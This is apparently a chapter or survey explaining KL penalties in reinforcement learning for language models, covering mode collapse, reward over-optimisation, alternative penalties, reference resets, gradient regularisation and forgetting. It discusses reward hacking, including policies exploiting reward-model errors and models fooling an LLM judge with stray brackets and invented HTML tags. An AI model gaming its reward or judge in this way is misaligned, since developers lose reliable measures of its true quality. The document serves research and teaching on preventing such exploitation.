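If two answers have equal rewards, the last factor is 1, so their odds stay the same as in the reference model. Suppose a question has two correct answers, with reference probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05, and wrong answers make up the other 0.50. Correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. With β = 0.2, the optimal policy gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.894 and 0.099, and the wrong answers a total of 0.007. Lowering β moves that total closer to zero, but the odds between the correct answers stay at nine to one.

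GX-Chen and colleagues use this to argue that the objective itself causes mode collapse, in which a model produces only one or a few of many good answers. Among answers with equal rewards, the one most probable under the reference model stays the most probable at every β. When rewards differ, a small β greatly magnifies the difference, because the ratio of two answers' probabilities grows exponentially with their reward difference divided by β. With β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, an answer whose reward is 0.1 higher becomes about 10⁴³ times as probable as another with the same reference probability. With β = 0.05, the factor would be only 7.4.

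Korbak and colleagues, using the same formula, had credited the penalty with preserving variety. Both claims can be right because they concern different settings. A large enough β keeps the policy close to a varied reference model, but when β is small and the reward is finely graded, like a reward model's score, trivial differences in score almost entirely determine which outputs the policy favors.

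The argument is weaker when correct answers earn equal rewards, because the optimum then keeps exactly as much variety among them as the reference model had. If the reference model is evenly split between two correct answers, the optimum is too, even at a very small β. "Collapse" describes this case only if the reference model already strongly favours one answer, or if the comparison is with an even spread over all correct answers. The 2026 conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is suitably cautious, stating that common settings "tend to" concentrate the target on a single high-reward region.

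*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimum. It concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, which appears to contradict the argument above. The proof is correct, but the probability can be as small as one part in 10⁴³, and no user would ever see an answer that rare.

Reversing the direction of the penalty doesn't solve the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with KL(ρ||π) in the objective, the optimum becomes β · ρ(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If two outputs have equal rewards, their relative odds again stay unchanged. In the three-summary example with β = 1, this version gives the exploit a probability of 0.65, compared with 0.42 for the usual penalty, even though it is called "mass-covering".

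### Collapse during training

GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave either answer a reward of 1. They tried several values of β and several random seeds. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured.

The formula explains only part of this result. Since the rewards were equal, the optimal policy would have kept the starting odds between 1 and 2, so it would never have favoured 2. A minority of the collapsed runs evidently did, so something in the training process must have pushed the policy further than the objective required.

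*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes a likely mechanism in training without a KL penalty, where the objective does not depend on how the policy divides its probability among correct answers.

1. The policy samples a batch of answers, and the more probable correct answer appears more often.
2. Each appearance contributes to the update, so the more common answer receives a larger push.
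3. The gap widens, which makes the next batch more uneven.
4. The rarer answer eventually stops appearing in the samples and can no longer recover.

In a small simulation with three correct answers, the policy collapsed onto one of them even when all three started equally probable. Which answer it collapsed onto depended on chance differences in the first few samples.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the feedback loop does not even need sampling noise. In their analysis of exact updates, the log-odds between answers i and j change at the rate

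pᵢ · aᵢ − pⱼ · aⱼ,

where p is an answer's probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's average reward. Two correct answers have the same advantage, so the one with the higher probability moves further ahead. The drift slows as wrong answers disappear, because the advantages shrink towards zero.

A KL penalty opposes this drift, as Sinha and colleagues conclude, but it also changes where training should end. With the penalty, the objective has a single optimum, and exact updates would eventually restore the reference odds. When β is small, the penalty pulls only weakly toward those odds, so a run can collapse long before the penalty corrects it. This fits the experiment with 1 and 2, which used small values of β.

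Incomplete sampling can also cause collapse, even with the penalty. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) analyses a policy that learns which answers are correct only from the reference model's samples. Suppose two correct answers have reference probabilities of 0.30 and 0.03. In ten samples, the first appears at least once 97% of the time and the second 26% of the time. If only the first appears, training treats the second like a wrong answer. At β = 0.1, the second answer's odds relative to the first then fall by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

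Collapse may do little harm for ticket summaries, since a company needs only one good summary of each ticket. It matters more when users want varied text, or when a developer samples many attempts at a hard problem and needs only one to be right. Korbak and colleagues note that even for summaries, a varied distribution helps show how uncertain the model is.

### Changing the reward to keep more answers

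GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which pays more for good answers that the reference model considers unlikely. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. In each batch, the good answer with the highest reference probability becomes the anchor, z. Every good answer y then receives the reward

r(z) + β · ln( ρ(z) / ρ(y) ),

while answers below the threshold keep their ordinary reward. The extra term exactly cancels the difference in reference probability, so all good answers are equally probable at the optimum. In the example with two correct answers and β = 0.2, the rarer one would receive 1 + 0.2 · ln 9 ≈ 1.44 instead of 1. Both correct answers would then have a probability of about 0.498.

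Many of the runs with MARA learned to produce 1 and 2 almost equally often. The benefit was less clear in a test of creative question answering with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Compared with a similar algorithm without MARA, the estimated number of distinct ideas in ten answers rose from 3.88 to 4.14, and the score from a second reward model rose from 1.28 to 1.45. Both gains are about the size of their statistical error. The gains were larger with a forward KL penalty (4.62 ideas and a score of 1.60), but a measure of how much the answers differ in meaning did not improve in either version.

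Other remedies also change the training signal for correct answers. Gai and colleagues subtract a multiple of the log-probability from the reward of correct answers only, because encouraging variety among all answers would also preserve wrong ones. This raised scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition by up to 6.7%. Lochab and colleagues penalize uneven probabilities among correct answers, which raised the share of AIME 2024 problems solved at least once in 64 attempts by up to ten percentage points.

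All of these methods depend on the score correctly identifying good answers. In the three-summary example, a threshold of 1 would class the exploit as good, and MARA would give it the same probability as the better summary. This would lower the exploit's probability from 0.89 to 0.42 at β = 0.5, but raise it from 0.09 to 0.24 at β = 4. The probability would rise most for an exploit that the reference model almost never produces, since the ordinary penalty would have kept it rare. MARA is therefore safer with an exact check than with a judge that the policy can exploit.

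## Does the penalty stop a model from exploiting errors in the reward?

A KL penalty usually reduces exploitation, but it doesn't reliably stop it. A reward model is typically trained on comparisons between answers that the SFT model wrote, so it should score similar answers more accurately than unfamiliar ones. The penalty helps by keeping the policy close to the SFT model. Suppose the longer ticket summary was better in every comparison, but no summary ran past five sentences. The reward model may then give its highest score to a two-page summary, which a policy close to the SFT model would almost never write.

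But KL divergence is an average over the policy's answers, so it can stay small even when some of those answers exploit errors in the reward.

### Over-optimisation curves

Measuring exploitation requires a score for true quality, and human judgements are too expensive to collect throughout training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

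The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score in reinforcement learning followed

gold score = d · (a − b · ln d),

where a and b are constants for a given proxy. By this formula the gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and is back at its starting level at d = exp(a/b), which is about 7.4 times as far in KL. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their peaks came later and were higher. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion.

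Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy had a higher proxy score at any given distance from its starting point, but the same gold score. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run at that point. They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far the policy moves from its own recent versions, which may have reduced the effect of an explicit penalty.

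Stopping near the peak in true quality is still valuable, but the developer needs a measure of true quality to find that peak. Finding the right β is just as hard because it requires the same measure.

DPO, which applies the same penalty implicitly, also over-optimises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a simple quadratic curve.

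### Rare exploits with very high scores

Suppose the reference model writes a certain exploit once in a million answers, and the reward model gives it 1,000 points when ordinary answers score about 0. The policy raises the exploit's probability to 0.01 and leaves everything else in proportion. The KL divergence is then

0.01 · ln( 0.01 / 0.000001 ) + 0.99 · ln( 0.99 / 0.999999 ) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 ≈ 0.08 nats.

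The mean reward rises by 10, and with β = 1 the penalty subtracts only 0.08. The other 99% of answers are no better than before, so the reward has risen without any improvement in quality.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that no value of β rules this out if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model. "Heavy-tailed" means that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If it falls as 1/t², for example, the policy can get the same gain from ever rarer exploits at ever lower cost:

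| Exploit's reward | Probability under the reference model | Probability after training | Gain in mean reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | 10 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³ | 10 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁴ | 10 | 0.001 |

If the probability fell as e⁻ᵗ instead, an exploit worth 1,000 would be so rare that raising its probability to 0.01 would add about 9.9 nats of KL divergence. The penalty could then stop the model from exploiting such errors.

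A reward with an upper limit can't cause this failure. If a judge scores answers from 1 to 5, an exploit in 1% of answers adds at most 0.04 to the mean. The policy can still exploit the judge, but to gain much it has to do so often, which moves it much further from the reference model.

Learned reward models have no such limit, so Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones. In the clearest test, Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The scores were roughly normally distributed, so their tails were light. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so worse exploits may exist.

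Light tails alone don't make the penalty safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises quality indefinitely. But Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are not independent.

In one of their examples, the reward is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for average ones. The highest scores then go mostly to average answers with large positive errors, so selecting harder for reward brings quality back to average. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

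### Replacing KL with chi-squared divergence

Chi-squared divergence penalises rare answers much more heavily:

χ²(π||ρ) = Σ π(y) · ( π(y) / ρ(y) ) − 1.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. For the exploit whose probability rose from one in a million to one in a hundred, the ratio is 10,000 and its logarithm is 9.2. That policy has a chi-squared divergence of about 100 and a KL divergence of 0.08.

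Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from it. Let c be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the reference model's answers, and measure both rewards in standard deviations on those answers. Then

true gain ≥ (1/c) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − c²) · χ² ) ).

If c = 0.8, χ² = 1 and the proxy gain is 0.9, the true reward rises by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² is 4 and the proxy gain is the same, the bound is −0.375, so the policy may be worse than the reference model. A developer needs gold labels to estimate c, and training may be unable to find a policy with a positive bound.

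Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a penalty proportional to the square root of χ². They tested the penalty on a language model, using a large reward model to represent true quality and a smaller one as the proxy. Each figure is the median of five runs at the best penalty strength.

| Training | True reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no reward training | 16.37 | 0.00 |
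| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Both penalties prevented a collapse in quality, which is good evidence that some anchor is better than none in a long training run. The difference between their results is smaller than the variation between KL runs.

A penalty can compare a policy with its reference by the actions they choose, or by the combinations of situations and actions they reach. The two comparisons are equivalent for a single written answer, but the choice matters more for a model that takes many steps, such as an agent using tools. In a simulator where a policy gives insulin to diabetic patients, the proxy reward was higher when costs were lower. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changed the distribution of actions, but it took the patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Training with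 the usual KL penalty on actions gave a true reward of −73.4, slightly below the reference policy's −72.6. Training with a chi-squared penalty on the combinations of situations and actions gave −47.6.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a chi-squared penalty to DPO by replacing ln z with z + ln z, where z is the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the KL penalty alone can multiply an answer's probability by up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The added term lowers that limit to roughly 11.

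They illustrate the benefit with four possible answers. A is common and decent (true reward 0.5), B is rare and excellent (1), C is rare and bad (0), and D is common and bad (0). Ten comparisons contain twenty sampled answers, so there is a 12% chance that neither B nor C appears among them. The reward model then has no way to tell the two apart and may give C the reward that B deserves. Solving for the optimum at β = 0.1 gives:

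| | A | B | C | D | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| KL penalty | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| KL and chi-squared | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

Part of the difference arises because the combined penalty is stronger at the same β. But the KL penalty alone reaches only 0.34 even at its best β here, about 0.55.

The same limit applies to rare good answers. If the limit is 11, a correct solution that the reference model writes once in a million attempts could appear at most 11 times in a million. Chi-squared is therefore probably a poor choice when the reward is an exact check and the aim is to find new solutions.

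### When the reference model is weak

All these penalties depend on the reference model already being fairly good. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) write in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* that a KL penalty can produce a good language model from a flawed reward, given "a sufficiently performant reference policy". Anchoring to a poor model mostly preserves its poor behaviour. If SFT has already made an exploit common, the penalty does little to discourage it.

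In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of pandemic policy, the penalty prevented the collapse to −29.57 that occurred without it, but it also prevented most of the possible improvement. The reference policy scored −12.26 and the best penalised policy −10.24, while a policy trained directly on the true reward reached −2.65.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose repairing the reward instead:

1. Train a policy on the proxy reward.
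2. Ask people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy.
3. Learn a correction to the reward from those preferences. The loss favours lowering rewards that were too high and leaves the reward alone where it already agrees with people.
4. Train again on the corrected reward, and repeat.

The reference policy can be mediocre because it is used here only for comparison. In simulated tasks known for reward hacking, the method needed substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. Those tasks did not include language models, but the ticket company could do something similar by having its support agents compare the policy's summaries with the SFT checkpoint's. The comparisons would soon reveal whether the judge rewards empty claims of accuracy.

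### Resetting the reference model

Developers can also update the reference model during training. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), simply extending one run led to a sudden drop on Codeforces, a set of programming-contest problems. Other runs stopped improving while their KL divergence rose sharply. Resetting the reference model and the optimiser's stored state allowed training to continue. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, attributes the idea to ProRL, a 2025 method by Liu and colleagues. According to the survey, the accumulated KL penalty eventually outweighs the reward, so replacing the reference with a recent copy of the policy lets learning resume.

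Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that resets also reduce exploitation. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They used a version of GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same prompt. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary.

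| Policy | SFT only | DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

When the reference model was reset during training, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the 2.8-billion-parameter one trained with a fixed reference. Every model benefited from resets except the larger Qwen model. Resets made little difference to DPO.

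In theory, resets should be equivalent to a weaker penalty. Each round multiplies the current probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them, so after k rounds the policy is proportional to ρ(y) · exp( k · r(y)/β ). This is the optimum for the original reference model with a penalty coefficient of β/k.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this equivalence and found that it held for the proxy reward but not for the true reward. After 1,200 steps, a run with resets and β = 0.3 reached about the same proxy reward as a run with a fixed reference and β = 0.06, but its true reward was significantly higher. No fixed β did as well as the resets. Lowering β in stages helped, but less than the resets did. The formula describes only where training should end, so the benefit must come from how training gets there.

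Ackermann and colleagues looked for the cause in the gradient, which measures how steeply the proxy reward changes with the policy's parameters. The gradient's size jumped after each reset and fell only once the reward had levelled off. As the gradient shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current answers. Resets therefore worked better when each round continued well after the reward stopped rising. Longer rounds gave better results but took too much computation, so the main experiments used 200 steps per round.

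### Penalising steep gradients

Gradient regularisation aims for the same effect directly and needs no reference model. If J is the policy's average proxy reward, training maximises

J − γ · ‖∇J‖²,

where γ sets the strength and ‖∇J‖ is the size of the gradient. Each update has four steps:

1. Sample answers, score them and compute the gradient.
2. Shift the parameters very slightly along that gradient.
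3. Compute the gradient again at the new point, using the same answers.
4. Return to the original parameters and update them with the first gradient plus a multiple of the difference between the two.

In one experiment, the second gradient raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Sampling the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the extra time was negligible.

The argument for the method is that many exploits are sharp peaks in the reward. A stray bracket or tag might lead a judge to give a wrong answer full marks, while a nearly identical answer without it scores badly. True quality rarely changes so abruptly, so a sharp peak is probably an error. Penalising the gradient steers the policy towards areas where small changes to an answer have little effect on its score.

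Ackermann and colleagues compared the methods on general instructions, using GPT-4.1 Nano both to provide the preferences for the reward models and to judge the final answers against reference answers. The figures are win rates for Qwen 2.5 models.

| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
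| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training. The KL penalty still gave better results than unregularised training, so it had a benefit beyond that of early stopping, unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The different algorithms may explain this, since Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch and did not use PPO's limit on each step.

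They repeated the whole procedure for the 1.5-billion-parameter model twice more. Gradient regularisation clearly did best when the reward model was weak. With the most accurate reward model, resets scored 42.4%, slightly above gradient regularisation at 40.2% and the KL penalty at 38.5%.

The next experiments used GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, with two kinds of reward. In one, a program checked the final answer. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored correctness from 1 to 5, with the true answer in its prompt. Both rewards gave up to 2 points for correctness and up to 3 for correct formatting. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

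| | 0.5B, exact check | 1.5B, exact check | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the judge and no regularisation, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. In these runs, models learned to fool the judge with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer. The KL penalty prevented the collapse, and gradient regularisation did better. But with either method, the model ended up less accurate than it did with an exact check and no regularisation, so a program is preferable to a judge wherever a program can check the answers.

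With the exact check, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about eight points. This supports developers who drop the penalty when rewards are verifiable, but the comparison is not quite fair because Ackermann and colleagues reused β = 0.05 from their earlier experiments without tuning it. A weaker penalty might have reduced accuracy less.

Even with exact checks, a model could still learn the wrong thing. Without regularisation, the smaller model focused on the easy formatting reward at the expense of accuracy. On MATH, a harder set of problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model kept improving on the easiest questions after step 250, while its accuracy on the hardest fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. With gradient regularisation, accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 15.4% to 16.2%, and overall accuracy was 57.6%, compared with 54.8% without it. These experiments did not include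 a KL penalty.

The method can also save money by allowing a smaller judge. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained with gradient regularisation and the 1.5-billion-parameter judge did as well as an unregularised one trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge, in 84 minutes instead of 88. The policies in these experiments had at most 3 billion parameters. Many student models are that size, but it is unclear how well the method works on larger ones.

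The theory behind it has larger gaps. The proof assumes that answers vary continuously and follow a normal distribution around a mean, but text consists of separate tokens. The proof also requires a measure of distance between answers under which true quality changes smoothly. Such a measure may not exist in mathematics, where one wrong digit can make a solution worthless.

The proof also covers only errors that form sharp peaks. If a judge rewards any wording of the claim that every detail has been checked, that exploit may form a broad plateau, and gradient regularisation could steer the policy towards it. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they didn't observe it. In their judge experiment, the gradient grew as the exploitation began, which suggests a simple warning sign for developers without gold labels, but it would miss exploits on a plateau.

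## Does staying close to the reference model prevent forgetting?

Models that stay close to their starting point usually forget less, but they can still lose particular abilities. Reward training often keeps a model close even without a KL penalty, because the model learns from its own answers. SFT on a teacher's answers tends to move the model further, and in most experiments the model forgets more.

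### Kinds of drift and how to measure them

The ticket company wants the model to change somewhat, since it could not otherwise learn to write better summaries. KL divergence measures only the total change, so each kind of change needs a separate test.

| Change | Example in the ticket model | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Better at the task (wanted) | Summaries now include the customer's deadline | Score against gold summaries |
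| Loss of fluency | Summaries turn into strings of keywords | Human ratings, or the probability a separate language model gives the text |
| Loss of earlier skills | The model no longer follows formatting instructions | Unrelated benchmarks, before and after training |
| Loss of safety behaviour | The model answers harmful requests it used to refuse | Refusal rate on harmful prompts, including disguised ones |

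Fluency was an early concern. In 2019, Lee, Cho and Kiela trained one model to translate French into English and a second to translate that English into German, with a reward for good German. The reward did not depend on whether the English in the middle was readable, so the English drifted away from normal English, a problem they called language drift.

In 2022, OpenAI found that reward training lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public benchmarks, so it added a term to the objective that raises the probability of ordinary pretraining text. Adding this term worked better than increasing the KL coefficient. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the approach effective but note that it requires complex data pipelines.

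Average scores can hide forgetting. When Kumar and colleagues trained Qwen vision-language models on a single new domain, accuracy at counting objects in pictures fell by up to 67%, but the average over all benchmarks stayed flat because science and reasoning scores rose. Kumar and colleagues recommend also reporting the average change over the k worst-affected benchmarks, starting with k = 1. If one benchmark falls by 60% and three others rise by 20%, the average change is zero, but the figure for k = 1 is −60%. Forgetting can also be hidden within one benchmark. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, found that accuracy can rise during reward training while the model stops solving some problems it had solved before.

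### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with reward training on four tasks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics answers and GPT-4o the chemistry answers, and they kept only answers with the correct final result. This SFT therefore resembles training on filtered silver labels.

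The researchers tested the language models on six benchmarks unrelated to the new task, covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and code. Because a single setting could favour either method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping earlier skills. Reward training improved accuracy on the new task with little change in earlier skills, while SFT caused substantial losses, especially when the new task was mathematics. Even a model with 14 billion parameters lost much of its ability in other areas when SFT brought it to high accuracy in chemistry.

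Shenfeld and colleagues studied what predicts forgetting using a small image network that they could train hundreds of times. For a picture of a handwritten 4, any even digit counted as correct, which made many different solutions equally good. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured forgetting by how much accuracy it lost on those pictures.

A simple curve based on the KL divergence between the original and trained networks, measured on the digit pictures, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Runs with SFT and reward training fell on the same curve. Measures of how far the network's weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58. For the language models, KL divergence was a weaker predictor than it was for the digit networks, with an R² of 0.71.

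The best predictor was KL(ρ||π). The direction used in the usual penalty, KL(π||ρ), predicted forgetting almost as well in the small network (0.93).

A similar pattern holds for safety. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on school mathematics and reports that both safety and helpfulness scores fell as the KL divergence grew. Helpfulness dropped consistently once the divergence reached about 0.3 per token. Scores fell less in larger models.

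### Why learning from one's own answers helps

Reward training may cause less forgetting because the model learns from its own current answers (on-policy data), or because it learns from wrong answers as well as correct ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two factors by comparing four methods on the chemistry task.

| | Uses correct and wrong answers | Uses correct answers only |
|---|---|---|
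| The model's own answers | GRPO | 1–0 Reinforce |
| Answers from other models | SimPO | SFT |

GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce both retained more of the model's earlier skills than SFT did, and they reached the same accuracy with a smaller KL divergence. SimPO behaved like SFT. Forgetting therefore depended on the source of the answers rather than on whether the model learned from mistakes.

The earlier example with two correct answers, at reference probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05, shows why. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the odds between the correct ones, KL(π||ρ) is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, the smallest value possible for a policy that is always right. A student that perfectly copies a teacher that always writes the rarer correct answer is also always right, but its divergence is ln 20, or about 3.00 nats.

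Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reward training with scores of 0 and 1 converges to the policy closest to the original model among those that always succeed. Neural networks don't meet all of these conditions, so the proof explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result. If forgetting depends on distance from the original model, SFT on answers that keep the model close to it should cause as little forgetting as reward training. This held in the small network, where SFT on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original network caused less forgetting than reward training, and SFT on a reward-trained network's outputs caused the same amount.

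Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran a comparison even closer to the usual silver-label recipe. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the SFT answers, and a check removed the wrong ones. They trained each smaller model on one task and tested it on the other tasks and on mathematics and safety. The table gives changes in percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

| Student and training task | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on the task | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
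|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

These GRPO runs had a KL penalty with β = 0.05. Removing it made little difference to forgetting, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. The penalty was therefore not the main reason that models forgot so little during reward training.

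The student's own answers also need to be recent. SFT on correct answers that the student had generated before training still caused severe forgetting. Qwen students that generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data forgot little or nothing, and did at least as well on the task as those trained on the 70-billion-parameter model's answers. This takes less computation than reward training, which needs new answers at every step.

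On-policy training may not be enough to prevent forgetting. In robot-control models, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that preventing forgetting also required a large pretrained model and LoRA.

### Why mode-seeking training can forget less

Chen and colleagues use a simulation in which bell curves stand for abilities to explain why reward training preserves old abilities better than SFT. One might expect the opposite, because SFT follows the "mass-covering" forward KL, while reward training follows the "mode-seeking" reverse KL.

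If the model is a single bell curve, it has to move away from the old ability to reach the new one. Forward KL then causes slightly less forgetting, reducing overlap with the old ability by 0.64, compared with 0.70 for reverse KL. If the model has two curves, one on the old ability and one nearer the new task, reverse KL moves the second curve to the new task and leaves the first mostly intact. Forward KL stretches the second curve and also takes probability from the first, whose overlap with the old ability falls by 0.12.

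The version with two curves is probably more realistic, because a language model has many separate abilities. But when Chen and colleagues moved the new target further away, training with reverse KL began to cause forgetting too. Reward training may therefore protect old skills less well when the new task is very different from anything the model already does.

### When the rules change

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) tested whether an 11-billion-parameter Llama model could apply what it had learned under different rules. In one task, the model followed written directions through a city. It chose compass directions such as "northeast" during training and relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. Reward training raised the share of correct steps under the new rules from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT cut it to 1.3%. In a card game, the jack, queen and king each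 counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Test accuracy rose from 11.5% to 15.0% with reward training and fell to 3.4% with SFT.

Developers may still need SFT before reward training. Chu and colleagues started reward training from an SFT model because SFT made the output format stable enough for rewards to work. The 1.3% probably overstates the forgetting, since a model that keeps answering "northeast" gets no credit even if it knows the way. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces much of the failure to training on fixed instructions. When the training data included varied instructions and written reasoning, SFT matched or beat reward training on the paper's benchmarks.

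The amount of training data also matters. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. Reward training raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per question from a larger Qwen model did worse, but reward training had used eight answers per question. When SFT used the same total, about 138,000 answers, it did about as well. SFT did better than reward training when 90% of its answers came from the reward-trained model and 10% from the larger one, but this mixture still requires reward training to produce the first model.

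Short training runs can also make SFT look worse than it is. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 20,480 mathematics answers with long reasoning from a larger model. After one pass through the data, the model was worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its instruction-following score was 68.9%, up from 64.2% before training, and its score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%. Weaker models improved little or got worse, so small students may not see the same gains. Training also made models less safe, and they gave reasons such as "for educational purposes" before answering harmful requests.

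### Adding a KL penalty to SFT

Developers can also add the penalty to SFT itself. For a target answer y, the loss becomes

L = −ln π(y) + β · KL(π||ρ),

where the second term compares the full distributions over the next token at each position. Suppose the teacher always begins with "Customer", while the reference model splits its probability evenly between "Customer" and "User". Plain SFT pushes the probability of "Customer" towards 1. With β = 0.5 the optimum is about 0.90, and with β = 5 it is about 0.58.

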